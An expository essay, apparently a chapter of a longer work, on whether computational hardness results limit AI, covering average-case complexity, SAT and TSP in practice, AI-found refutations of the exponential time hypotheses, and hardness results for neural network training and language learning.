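How hard a problem is on average can depend on the distribution of its inputs. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that if inputs with shorter descriptions get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction, the average case is as bad as the worst case up to a constant factor. The hardest input of each length gets a large share of the weight because it has a short description, namely "the input of length n on which this method takes longest". Real data are much more compressible than random data, but this theorem shows that compressibility alone doesn't make inputs easy.

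In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in how hard the problems in NP are. He illustrated them with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting problems Gauss can't solve. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs, exist in two of the worlds.

| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
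| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | Nothing, since Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher could check |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Find a hard problem, but only by working about as long as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Set problems that defeat Gauss, without knowing the answers either |
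| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Set problems that defeat Gauss and then reveal the answers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists, so strangers can agree on a secret over a tapped line | Share a secret with the rest of the class while Gauss listens |

Nobody knows which of Impagliazzo's five worlds we live in, though the security of online banking depends on its being Cryptomania, where secure public-key cryptography is possible. Even if it is, that doesn't establish the limit on AI that sceptics argue for. "Hard on average" in Cryptomania means that some efficient process generates hard inputs, as a program that picks random keys does. It doesn't follow that timetabling or conversation generates them.

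### Problems that are easier than their worst case

SAT solving is the standard example. Gwern notes that people routinely use SAT solvers for computer security, theorem proving and checking programs for errors, and that planning problems translated into SAT can have millions of variables and clauses.

One explanation is that real formulas have what Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman in 2003 called backdoors. A backdoor is a small set of variables whose values, once set, let a solver quickly settle all the others. In a logistics-planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables, they found a backdoor of 12, which has only 4,096 possible settings, so the formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty.

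The travelling salesman problem is a similar case. The best method with a guaranteed running time takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which for 85,900 cities is a number more than 25,000 digits long. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Their program first solved an easier problem, in which a tour may use a fraction of a connection between two points. The answer to this problem can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so it gives a lower bound. The program then added rules that excluded impossible fractions, which raised the bound until it equalled the length of the best tour found. This took more than a century of processor time, spread over many machines.

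Finding an almost perfect answer takes far less computation than finding a perfect one. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. On a trip of 40,000 km, that adds at most 19 km.

Whether the travelling salesman problem is typically hard depends on whether the salesman needs the best tour or a very good one. Finding the best tour remains hard even for typical maps. In 2014, Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle measured the leading exact program on randomly placed cities and found that its median running time grew roughly like 1.24 to the power √n, where n is the number of cities. Going from 1,000 cities to 4,000 therefore multiplies the median time by about 950.

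The worst case matters when an opponent chooses the inputs. Quicksort, a common way of sorting a list, is usually faster than merge sort, but its worst case is much slower, at about n² steps for a list of n items. Gwern points out that an attacker who can choose the list can force the slow case and overload a server. The same caution applies to any AI system that accepts inputs from strangers.

In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow describes Optiland, a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP but in which codes still work. He argued in 2022 that we were heading there, and he now finds it hard to name a practical problem, other than breaking codes, for which we still need P = NP. Optiland is compatible with Cryptomania, because one-way functions can exist while most of the problems people care about are easy. As an example of how fast this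 has happened, he thought in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but less than five years later it was finding proofs itself.

### Problems that are hard on typical inputs

Some sources produce hard inputs most of the time. In random 3-SAT, for example, a program builds a formula by choosing the variables in each clause at random. When there are few clauses, almost any method finds values that satisfy the formula. When there are very many, contradictions turn up quickly. Experiments in the early 1990s showed that the hardest formulas lie in between, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

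Today's solvers also provably struggle with many random formulas, and the proof needs no unproved assumption. When a solver of the usual kind reports that a formula has no solution, its record of dead ends amounts to a proof in a simple logical system called resolution. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost every random formula with a fixed, large enough number of clauses per variable has only exponentially long resolution proofs, so these solvers must take exponential time on almost all such formulas. A different kind of method could do better, but theorists often assume that no efficient method can show that these formulas have no solution. *On Learning vs. Refutation* discusses the limits on learning that they derive from this assumption.

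Ciphers are designed to be hard to break for typical keys. A cipher that was hard to break only in the worst case would be useless, because people choose their keys at random. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine testing a billion billion of them a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. SAT solvers that handle industrial formulas fail when the formula encodes the search for the key to a well-designed cipher at full strength.

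For a few problems, such as the discrete logarithm, which underlies some public-key cryptography, mathematicians can prove that typical inputs are as hard as the worst ones. Dividing the powers of 2 from 2¹ to 2¹⁰ by 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1. The problem is to find the exponent from the remainder, so the answer for 9 is 6. With a prime number hundreds of digits long instead of 11, nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers.

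Suppose someone has a method that works for only 1% of remainders, and a particular remainder, 9, is not among them:

1. Pick a random power, say 3. Since 2³ = 8, multiply 9 by 8 to get 72, which leaves the remainder 6.
2. Try the method on 6. If it works, it gives the power 9.
3. Subtract the 3 again to get 6, the answer for the original remainder.
4. If the method fails, pick another random power and start again.

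For some problems, any input can be turned into a random one, so a method that works on 1% of inputs can solve any input in about 100 attempts on average. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a similar link for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Most of the newer ciphers meant to resist quantum computers use lattice problems. But most NP-hard problems have no known link of this kind, so their worst-case hardness is little evidence of how hard typical inputs are.

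### Limits on approximation

Approximation also has proven limits. An algorithm could try to satisfy most of a 3-SAT formula's clauses instead of all of them. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of its eight settings, so tossing a coin for each variable satisfies seven clauses out of eight on average. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

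Another example is vertex cover, where the task is to place as few guards as possible at a town's crossings so that every street has a guard at at least one end. A simple method is to pick any unguarded street, put a guard at each end, and repeat until every street is guarded. Any solution needs a guard at one end or the other of each street picked, so this method uses at most twice the minimum number. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing noticeably fewer than twice the minimum is NP-hard. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists this conjecture among 372 major open problems that OpenAI's AI had solved, and notes that the program Lean has checked the proof.

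These theorems are still about the worst case. They show that no fast method can guarantee a good approximation for every formula or every possible town, but a fast method may still do very well on the towns that exist.

Cognitive scientists have had a similar dispute about the mind. Many of them model thinking as Bayesian inference, which means working out how probable each explanation is given the evidence. Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, so modellers often say that the brain approximates it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected in 2011 that approximating it is NP-hard too.

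The formula from the first section shows why. If a fair coin sets each of a, b and c to true or false, the chance that all three clauses are true is 5/8, since five of the eight settings work. In general, the chance is the number of working settings divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. A method that always came within a factor of two of the right probability would have to answer zero when no setting works and more than zero when at least one does, so it would solve 3-SAT. Simulating the coin tosses many times gives a good estimate of 5/8, but it would almost certainly miss a single working setting among 2¹⁰⁰.

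The objection is correct for a modeller who says only that the brain approximates. Kwisthout and colleagues recommended finding restrictions that make the inference tractable and checking whether they hold in the situations people face. For example, inference is quick when each event depends on only a few others and the links form a tree. They therefore rejected approximation alone as a reply to intractability, but left open the possibility that real situations have a structure that makes inference easy.

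### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

All these results assume at most that P ≠ NP or that some cipher is secure. Many sharper claims depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is that as the clauses in a SAT problem get longer, trying every setting of the variables becomes close to the best possible method. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a maximum clause length k for which no method solves k-SAT with n variables in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

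OpenAI's model found a method that handles k-SAT for every fixed k. Apart from minor factors, it takes 2 to the power C × n × log log n/√(log n), where C is a constant. This is below 2^(cn) for every c once n is large enough, because √(log n) eventually outgrows log log n. It does so extremely slowly. Here is how much of n remains in the exponent if we take C to be 1:

| Number of variables | Exponent |
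| --- | --- |
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | n |
| 2²⁵⁶ | n/2 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | n/16 |

Szeider calculated a threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses for the faster of the two versions of the algorithm in OpenAI's paper. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The version in the main text tries every setting of the variables for any formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Fortnow concludes that nothing like this will ever beat the solvers that engineers use now.

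The other refutations that month make little practical difference either. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points on a map. Theorists thought it needed about n³ steps for n points, and an Anthropic model found a method that takes about n^2.9995, according to Computational Complexity. Ignoring constant factors, that saves less than 1% of the steps on a map of a million points.

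Other mathematicians simplified the proofs within days. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a simplified proof by Shiva Kintali, which gives a method that takes about 2^(εn) steps for every ε > 0. The method starts by splitting the formula into many formulas with fewer clauses, a step that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had developed in their work on ETH.

Theorists had known that these assumptions might fail. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in strong assumptions such as SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, but that nobody was likely to disprove them soon. The blog post *waves hazards and guesses* (2016) suggested treating results that depend on SETH as extrapolations, unlike results that need no assumption. By 2026, AI had settled both SETH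 and the Unique Games Conjecture.

### What lost its support

Since ETH was refuted, some earlier hardness claims have turned out to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and k-set cover among the problems that can now be solved faster than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reports that recent work has also refuted the k-clique hypothesis, which held that a 1985 method for finding k mutually joined points was essentially the best possible.

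Other claims have lost their support, but nobody has refuted them. The difficulty is often in translating the problem to 3-SAT. For example, a problem might require the guards to form a connected network. The natural formula for this uses about n log n variables instead of n, so the new method takes longer than 2ⁿ steps.

Many claims survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. The hypothesis is that no method solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. OpenAI's method is slower than that, so it doesn't refute the older hypothesis.

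Reductions can still extend this hardness to other problems. For finding the shortest tour through points on a flat map, a reduction turns a formula of size s into a map of about s² points. A method that took 2^(n^0.49) steps on n points would then solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which the hypothesis rules out. ETH had ruled out algorithms much faster than 2^√n for these maps, and the older hypothesis gives nearly the same limit. Hoos and Stützle's measurements on random cities also had √n in the exponent, so worst-case and typical running times seem to grow in much the same way here.

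Computer scientists had also used SETH to argue that many everyday tasks need about n² steps. Most of those arguments use the orthogonal-vectors problem. Suppose a firm has a million job candidates and a million interviewers, and each person has a row of 0s and 1s marking their busy hours. The problem is to decide whether some candidate and some interviewer have no busy hour in common. Checking every pair takes 10¹² comparisons. The orthogonal-vectors conjecture is that for every ε > 0, there is a c such that no method can solve the problem for n candidates and n interviewers in n^(2−ε) steps when the rows have length c log n.

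SETH implies this conjecture but not the reverse, so the conjecture could be true even though SETH is false. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that it is still open and that nobody knows how to use the new satisfiability methods against it. Chukhin also proved a version of it, with slightly longer rows, for circuits with a fixed number of stages. Such circuits are so weak that they need exponentially many gates even to compute parity, so the result is only modest evidence about ordinary computers.

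According to *Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024), most hardness results that cite the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) start from the orthogonal vectors problem, so they need only the conjecture that this problem is hard in the worst case. The paper also gives a faster algorithm for random vectors, so the conjecture doesn't describe the average case even if it is true.

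Lower bounds on attention in transformers are among the worst-case results that do apply to problems people meet. Computing attention directly means comparing every position in a text with every other, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 10 billion comparisons. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that, if the orthogonal-vectors conjecture is true, no method avoids this quadratic growth when the lists of numbers being compared are long enough, even if approximate answers are allowed.

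Huang and Chen found a faster method for short lists. For a text of length n, it takes nearly linear time when each list has two or three numbers, and about n^1.33 steps when it has four or five. For lists of 64 numbers, a common length in real models, their formula gives about n^1.94, and hidden constant factors could easily cancel that saving. Even without the saving, n² steps is tractable. The bound means that very long texts take a lot of computation, but it is no reason to think that general AI is out of reach.

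This table shows where some of the claims stand:

| Claim | What it depended on | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertex cover needs 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0 | ETH | False |
| Shortest routes between all pairs of points need about n³ steps | A separate conjecture | False |
| Orthogonal vectors need about n² steps | SETH | Open |
| Measuring how many edits turn one text into another needs about n² steps | SETH, by way of orthogonal vectors | Still follows from the orthogonal-vectors conjecture |
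| Attention needs about n² steps | Orthogonal vectors | Still follows from the orthogonal-vectors conjecture |
| Guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the clauses is intractable | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| The Ingenia Theorem | No fast randomised method for NP-hard problems | Unaffected |

Theorists have started proposing replacement assumptions. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) introduces one that would again imply that the edit problem needs quadratic time. Gasarch suggests conjecturing that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" a slightly faster method. Some limits on learning do not rely on ETH. For example, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) derives its limits from the assumed difficulty of a lattice problem.

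### Weaknesses in deployed ciphers

Ciphers are the best evidence that typical inputs can be hard, but the evidence that any one cipher is hard to break is mostly that experts have tried for years and failed. The evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis is similar.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

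Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery doesn't break RSA-2048, a widely used standard whose security depends on large numbers being hard to factor.

It is hard to judge how much this finding matters without the details, because a weakness can make a cipher easier to break than its designers intended and still leave it far too hard for any real computer to break. The finding lowers confidence that particular problems are hard on typical inputs, but it gives little reason to think that no such problems exist, since the newer ciphers are unaffected.

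### How to tell whether a real task is typically hard

We first need to specify where the inputs come from and what counts as success. Both matter a great deal in the travelling salesman problem. Algorithms can find a tour within 0.05% of the shortest for nearly two million cities, but finding the shortest tour for a few thousand random cities can take a very long time.

If a program quickly solves fresh inputs from a given source, the task is easy for that source at the sizes tested, even if a theorem shows that the worst case is hard. If every known program fails, the task may be hard, or people may not have found the right method. Researchers can learn more by testing programs on increasingly large inputs from the same source, as Hoos and Stützle did, and measuring whether running time grows polynomially or exponentially with input size. These measurements only show how the tested programs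 behave, and the pattern could change at larger sizes.

Stronger evidence would be a reduction from a problem that is hard on typical inputs, such as breaking a lattice cipher, to the task on the inputs it gets in practice. Any fast method for the task would then break the cipher. The reduction has to produce inputs that look like the real ones. Otherwise it has the flaw Guerzhoy found in the proof of the Ingenia Theorem, where the hard inputs came from a source unrelated to people.

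Many tasks important to general AI, such as managing a project or comforting a friend, have no agreed measure of input size and no probability distribution over cases that anyone can specify. Nobody can yet state precisely, let alone prove, that such a task is typically hard. For these tasks, the only available test is to see how well systems do on new cases.

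## Whether hardness results for learning apply to real training

Theorists proved versions of neural network training computationally intractable decades before the Ingenia Theorem, but engineers have still trained larger and larger networks. The theorems are correct, so real training must differ from the problems they describe.

### Fitting a three-neuron network

The simplest kind of artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is above a threshold. Training means finding weights that give the right outputs. In 1987 J. Stephen Judd proved that deciding whether a given network has weights that fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. The problem remains NP-complete even if the network has to be right on only two thirds of the examples.

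Judd's networks were irregular and grew with the number of inputs. In 1988, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that training can be hard even with three neurons. Two of them read all the inputs and the third combines their outputs.

The proof turns a puzzle into training data. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have to split into two groups, but Ann and Bob can't be together, and neither can Bob and Cat. With many people and forbidden sets of three, this kind of puzzle is NP-hard. To translate it, give the network one input per person. The correct output is "no" for each person alone, and "yes" for nobody and for each forbidden set:

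| Ann, Bob, Cat | Correct output | Total for the Ann–Cat neuron | Total for the Bob neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | no | −1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | no | 3 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | −1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | 2 | 2 |

The weights come from a solution to the puzzle that puts Ann and Cat in one group and Bob in the other. Each group has a neuron with weight −1 for its members and 3 for everyone else. A neuron fires if its total is above −½, and the network outputs "yes" if both neurons fire. If Ann and Bob shared a group, their neuron's total in the fifth row would be −2 and the network would get that row wrong. Blum and Rivest add six more examples so that the third neuron cannot combine the other two in any other way. With these examples, suitable weights exist only if the puzzle has a solution.

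Blum and Rivest noted that a different network might fit the same data easily, and gave an example. Training is also NP-complete for a version whose output neuron fires when exactly one of the other two does. But a single neuron can fit any data that this network can fit, if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. Finding that neuron's weights takes polynomial time, and 100 inputs give about 5,000 products.

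Exact training may be even harder than NP-complete problems. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) that it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem most theorists think is harder than any in NP. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extends this result to ordinary two-layer networks with two outputs.

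These results all concern getting a fixed-size network's error below an exact threshold. Engineers can choose a bigger network, and they only need it to do well on new examples.

### Codes as learning problems

Other hardness results apply whatever form the learner's answer takes. Kearns and Valiant proved such results in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* by treating codebreaking as a learning problem.

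In a toy version of the RSA cipher, anyone can encode a number below 33 by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. For example, 4 becomes 64, which leaves 31. An eavesdropper can encode as many numbers as she likes, and each one gives her an example of decoding, such as "31 decodes to 4". The decoding rule is short. It raises the encoded number to the seventh power and takes the remainder again. If she could learn that rule from examples, she could read everyone's messages. Cryptographers assume that she can't learn it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

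Kearns and Valiant refined this idea to find the simplest functions that are hard to learn. They proved that a fast method for learning logical formulas, finite automata (machines with a fixed amount of memory) or a simplified kind of neural network would break RSA, even if the learned rule were only slightly better than guessing.

The proof applies to learners that must succeed on every source of examples, including encrypted messages, so it doesn't settle whether speech or photographs are hard to learn. It does show that no method can learn every simple rule from data.

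### Hidden parities

Ciphers are artificial, but theorists also know a very simple task that defeats the usual way of training networks. The data are strings of n random bits. The label is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the positions, and the learner has to work out which positions count. (In the parity problem for transformers, every position counted.) Here is how many subsets there are:

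| Number of hidden positions | Subsets of 30 bits | Subsets of 100 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 435 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 3,921,225 |
| 10 | about 30 million | about 17 trillion |
| Any number | about 1.1 billion | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Suppose the hidden positions are 3, 7 and 12, and a learner has found 3 and 7. Its answer is right whenever bit 12 is 0 and wrong whenever bit 12 is 1, so it scores 50%, no better than chance. If it guesses 3, 7, 12 and 20, it is right only when bit 20 is 0, which is also half the time. Any two different subsets give answers that agree on exactly half of all strings. Every wrong guess therefore scores 50%, however close it is, and the learner can't tell from its score when it is getting closer.

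Training a neural network usually starts from random weights. A program computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this many times, using a few examples at each step.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that when a network is trained to compute a parity (whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s), the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is hidden. For n-bit inputs, the gradient's variance across the possible subsets is at most proportional to 1/2ⁿ, whatever the network's design. At 30 bits, that factor is about one billionth. In their experiment, a network trained on inputs of about 30 bits did no better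 than chance after a reasonable training time.

This is a case of a more general limit. In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, a learner can only ask for averages over the data, which come with small errors. A gradient computed from many examples is such an average. In this model, finding k hidden positions among n takes a number of queries that grows like nᵏ.

Yet Gaussian elimination can find a hidden parity quickly. Each example gives an equation in 30 unknowns, one for each position, and the unknown is 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't. Forty random examples are enough to solve for all the unknowns 99.9% of the time. Elimination fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong, and theorists believe that the noisy version is hard for every method.

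What a neural network can learn depends on how it is trained. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that any efficient method can learn, if it starts from a specially built network. That network in effect contains a computer that runs the other method. Nobody trains networks this way, but the result means that a proof that neural networks cannot learn some efficiently learnable task would have to restrict the kind of network or training it covers. Abbe and Sandon also proved that no starting network can learn parities when training uses slightly noisy gradients averaged over the whole data set.

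### Networks that learned small parities

Ordinary training does work when only a few positions are hidden. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four hidden positions. Every main design reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts at the best learning rate. Transformers were less robust and needed larger batches of examples.

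In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly, while the weights on the hidden positions grew all along. If the networks had been guessing these positions at random, some would have succeeded unusually early, but none did in a million runs.

The reason is that a neuron might start by detecting whether more than half of the bits are 1, which is very slightly related to many different parities at once, rather than by guessing one subset. The gradient for a hidden position therefore differs a little from the gradient for the others. In the case Barak and colleagues analysed, this difference shrinks like 1/n^((k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring constant factors. At 30 bits, that is about 900 examples for three hidden positions, 27,000 for four and 20 trillion for ten, whereas elimination needs about 40 in every case.

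For larger n, the number of steps grew faster than the same formula predicts. Making the networks wider helped only up to a point. The experiments therefore agree with the theory, since networks learn small hidden parities with close to the amount of computation that the statistical query model requires, and large ones remain impractical to learn.

### Larger networks

Training is easier in practice than in the worst case partly because engineers use networks much larger than the task needs. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, pointed out that fitting the examples becomes easy if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 neurons in that layer, an engineer can leave the earlier layers at random values and solve for the last set of weights, which is like solving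 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns.

A network that large will probably just memorise the examples, so the argument doesn't explain good performance on new data. But a moderate increase in size also helps. Livni and colleagues generated data from a random network with 60 hidden neurons and trained networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 to imitate it. The larger networks learned much faster.

Proofs from 2018 onwards showed that gradient descent can fit the training data if the network is wide enough, because the weights then barely move from their starting values. But networks whose weights barely move can't learn hidden parities unless they are about as large as the number of candidate subsets. For ten hidden positions among 100 bits, that would be trillions of weights. Barak and colleagues' small networks learned parities because their weights moved further from their starting values.

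A network's size does not fully explain why training works in practice. Livni and colleagues showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small two-layer network can compute, even if the learner may use a larger network. Some of the explanation must therefore come from the data.

### Partial credit and simple rules

The bits in the parity problem are independent fair coins, which almost no real data resemble. Suppose instead that each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, and that the hidden positions are again 3, 7 and 12:

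| Positions guessed | Accuracy with fair-coin bits | Accuracy if a tenth of the bits are 1s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (always "even") | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 50% | 82% |
| 3, 7 | 50% | 90% |
| 3, 7, 12 | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 7, 12, 20 | 50% | 90% |

Each correct position now raises the score and each wrong one lowers it, so a learner can find the positions one at a time. Several groups have proved that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have this kind of structure.

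A network can also learn some targets in stages. If the correct output is a sum of three scores, one depending on bit a, one on the parity of a and b, and one on the parity of a, b and c, a network can find a first, then b, then c. If the output depends only on the parity of all three, it has to find them all at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call the largest number of inputs that a network must find at once the "leap". They conjecture that with d random inputs, training time grows like d² for a leap of one or two, and like d to the power of the leap for larger leaps. With 1,000 inputs, that is about a million steps for a leap of one and a billion for a leap of three, apart from constant factors. They prove a version of this for some two-layer networks.

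People can add partial credit themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on sets of small pictures, each containing a sloping line, to tell whether the number of upward slopes was odd. Networks given only the final answer learned much more slowly as the sets grew, until they made no progress. Networks that also received the correct slope for each picture learned the task in far fewer steps. Worked solutions, which helped transformers learn arithmetic in the experiments by Feng and colleagues, probably help for the same reason.

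Training also seems to favour simple rules. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks to sort pictures into two classes, such as animals and objects. Early in training, a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, accounted for nearly all of the networks' success. On one task it accounted for 80% of what the network had learned by the end of this phase, against 31% for an equally accurate random classifier. The networks then learned more complex rules but kept what they had gained from the simple one.

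This helps to explain why large networks do well on new pictures even though they could have memorised the training pictures. The explanation works only because a simple rule gets many pictures right. When a hidden parity depends on two or more fair-coin bits, each bit alone is unrelated to the answer, so training can't start by learning from single bits. Nakkiran and colleagues tested small image tasks and one artificial task, and they did not define complexity in general, so their finding is a pattern that a theory would have to explain.

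### Learning a language from examples

A famous impossibility theorem about language learning also concerns a harder task than the one machines perform. In 1967 Mark Gold studied a learner that receives sentences from an unknown language one at a time, with no examples of ungrammatical sentences. After each sentence, the learner picks a language from a list of candidates. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always picks the right one. Gold proved that no learner can do this in general, even when the candidates are only the simple languages that finite automata can describe.

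Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give a version of the proof that uses numbers in place of sentences. Say the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. An opponent can defeat any learner as follows:

1. List 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up". It must guess this eventually, because if the list continued in the same way for ever, this would be the right answer.
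2. List −1, then continue upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up".
3. Do the same with −2, −3 and so on.

Every integer eventually appears in the list, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner keeps returning to wrong guesses forever.

Producing new members of the set is much easier than identifying the set. Here the learner can add 1 to the largest number it has seen. If the candidates also include sets with gaps, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, two examples are enough to produce new members. Any candidate that contains 8 and 14 must also contain 20, 26 and every later number in steps of 6.

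Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner shown examples from an unknown language on a list of candidates can, after some point, produce only new and correct sentences of that language. This holds for every list of candidates, as long as each language is infinite and the learner can check whether a given sentence belongs to a given candidate. The proof requires no assumptions about probabilities or patterns in the data, and the examples can come in any order.

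Using the first candidate that fits the examples can fail. If the list starts with "all integers" and the true language is the even numbers, "all integers" will always fit, so the learner can keep producing odd numbers. Their method searches a growing part of the list for candidates that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits, then produces sentences from the last one it finds. Each earlier candidate that leaves out part of the true language eventually conflicts with an example. After that, the true language passes the test, and any later candidate that passes lies inside it, so the sentences produced belong to the true language.

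This shows that Gold's theorem does not prevent a language model from writing correct sentences, because the model never has to name the grammar of English. But the result is very far from explaining language models. The learner never finds out when it has started to be right, and there is no general limit on how many examples it needs to reach that point. If the list of candidate languages is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough.

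### Work since 2024

The method also tends to produce sentences from a narrower and narrower part of the language, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether learners have to give up variety to be correct. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, for a large class of models and most lists of languages, a model can't both avoid errors and cover the whole language. Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed in 2025 that a learner can still always produce a fixed share of the target language, and later proved that the largest share a learner can guarantee is one half. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) finds a gap between the best variety possible for each language separately and what one learner can guarantee for a whole family.

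Other papers study more realistic conditions. Real models never stop making mistakes, so *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) measures how often a learner is right and how much of the language it covers, instead of requiring perfection after some point. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies learners that can't store every example. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), an error detector given only correct sentences faces the same obstacle as Gold's learner, but one also given labelled mistakes can succeed.

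The number of examples needed is a more serious problem for applying the theorem in practice. Arenas et al. (2025), in *Language Generation*, showed that this number can be enormous even for simple, well-studied families of languages, and in some cases grows faster than any computable function. Real models learn from a large but limited amount of text, so natural language must be much easier than the worst case.

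In *GenLimitLib* (September 2026), Li and Zhang built a library of computer-checked results from 30 papers in the field. While building it, they found that a published proof relied on a false claim, which a counterexample with only two languages disproves, and they repaired the proof. The same month, *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gave an exact condition for when generation is possible, including for uncountable collections of languages.

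### The missing theory

No accepted theory explains why large-scale training succeeds. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that one is coming, but they write that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error. They expect the theory to look like physics, with accurate predictions of typical behaviour instead of guarantees for the worst case. Some parts of it already exist. For example, theorists have worked out how to scale a network's settings with its width, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse the settings in a large one.

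The data are much harder to describe. Photographs and sounds share statistical regularities, such as similar patterns at different scales, and word frequencies follow nearly the same law in many languages. These regularities partly explain why one training method works on such different material, but not why a network that learns to predict text also learns to write working programs.

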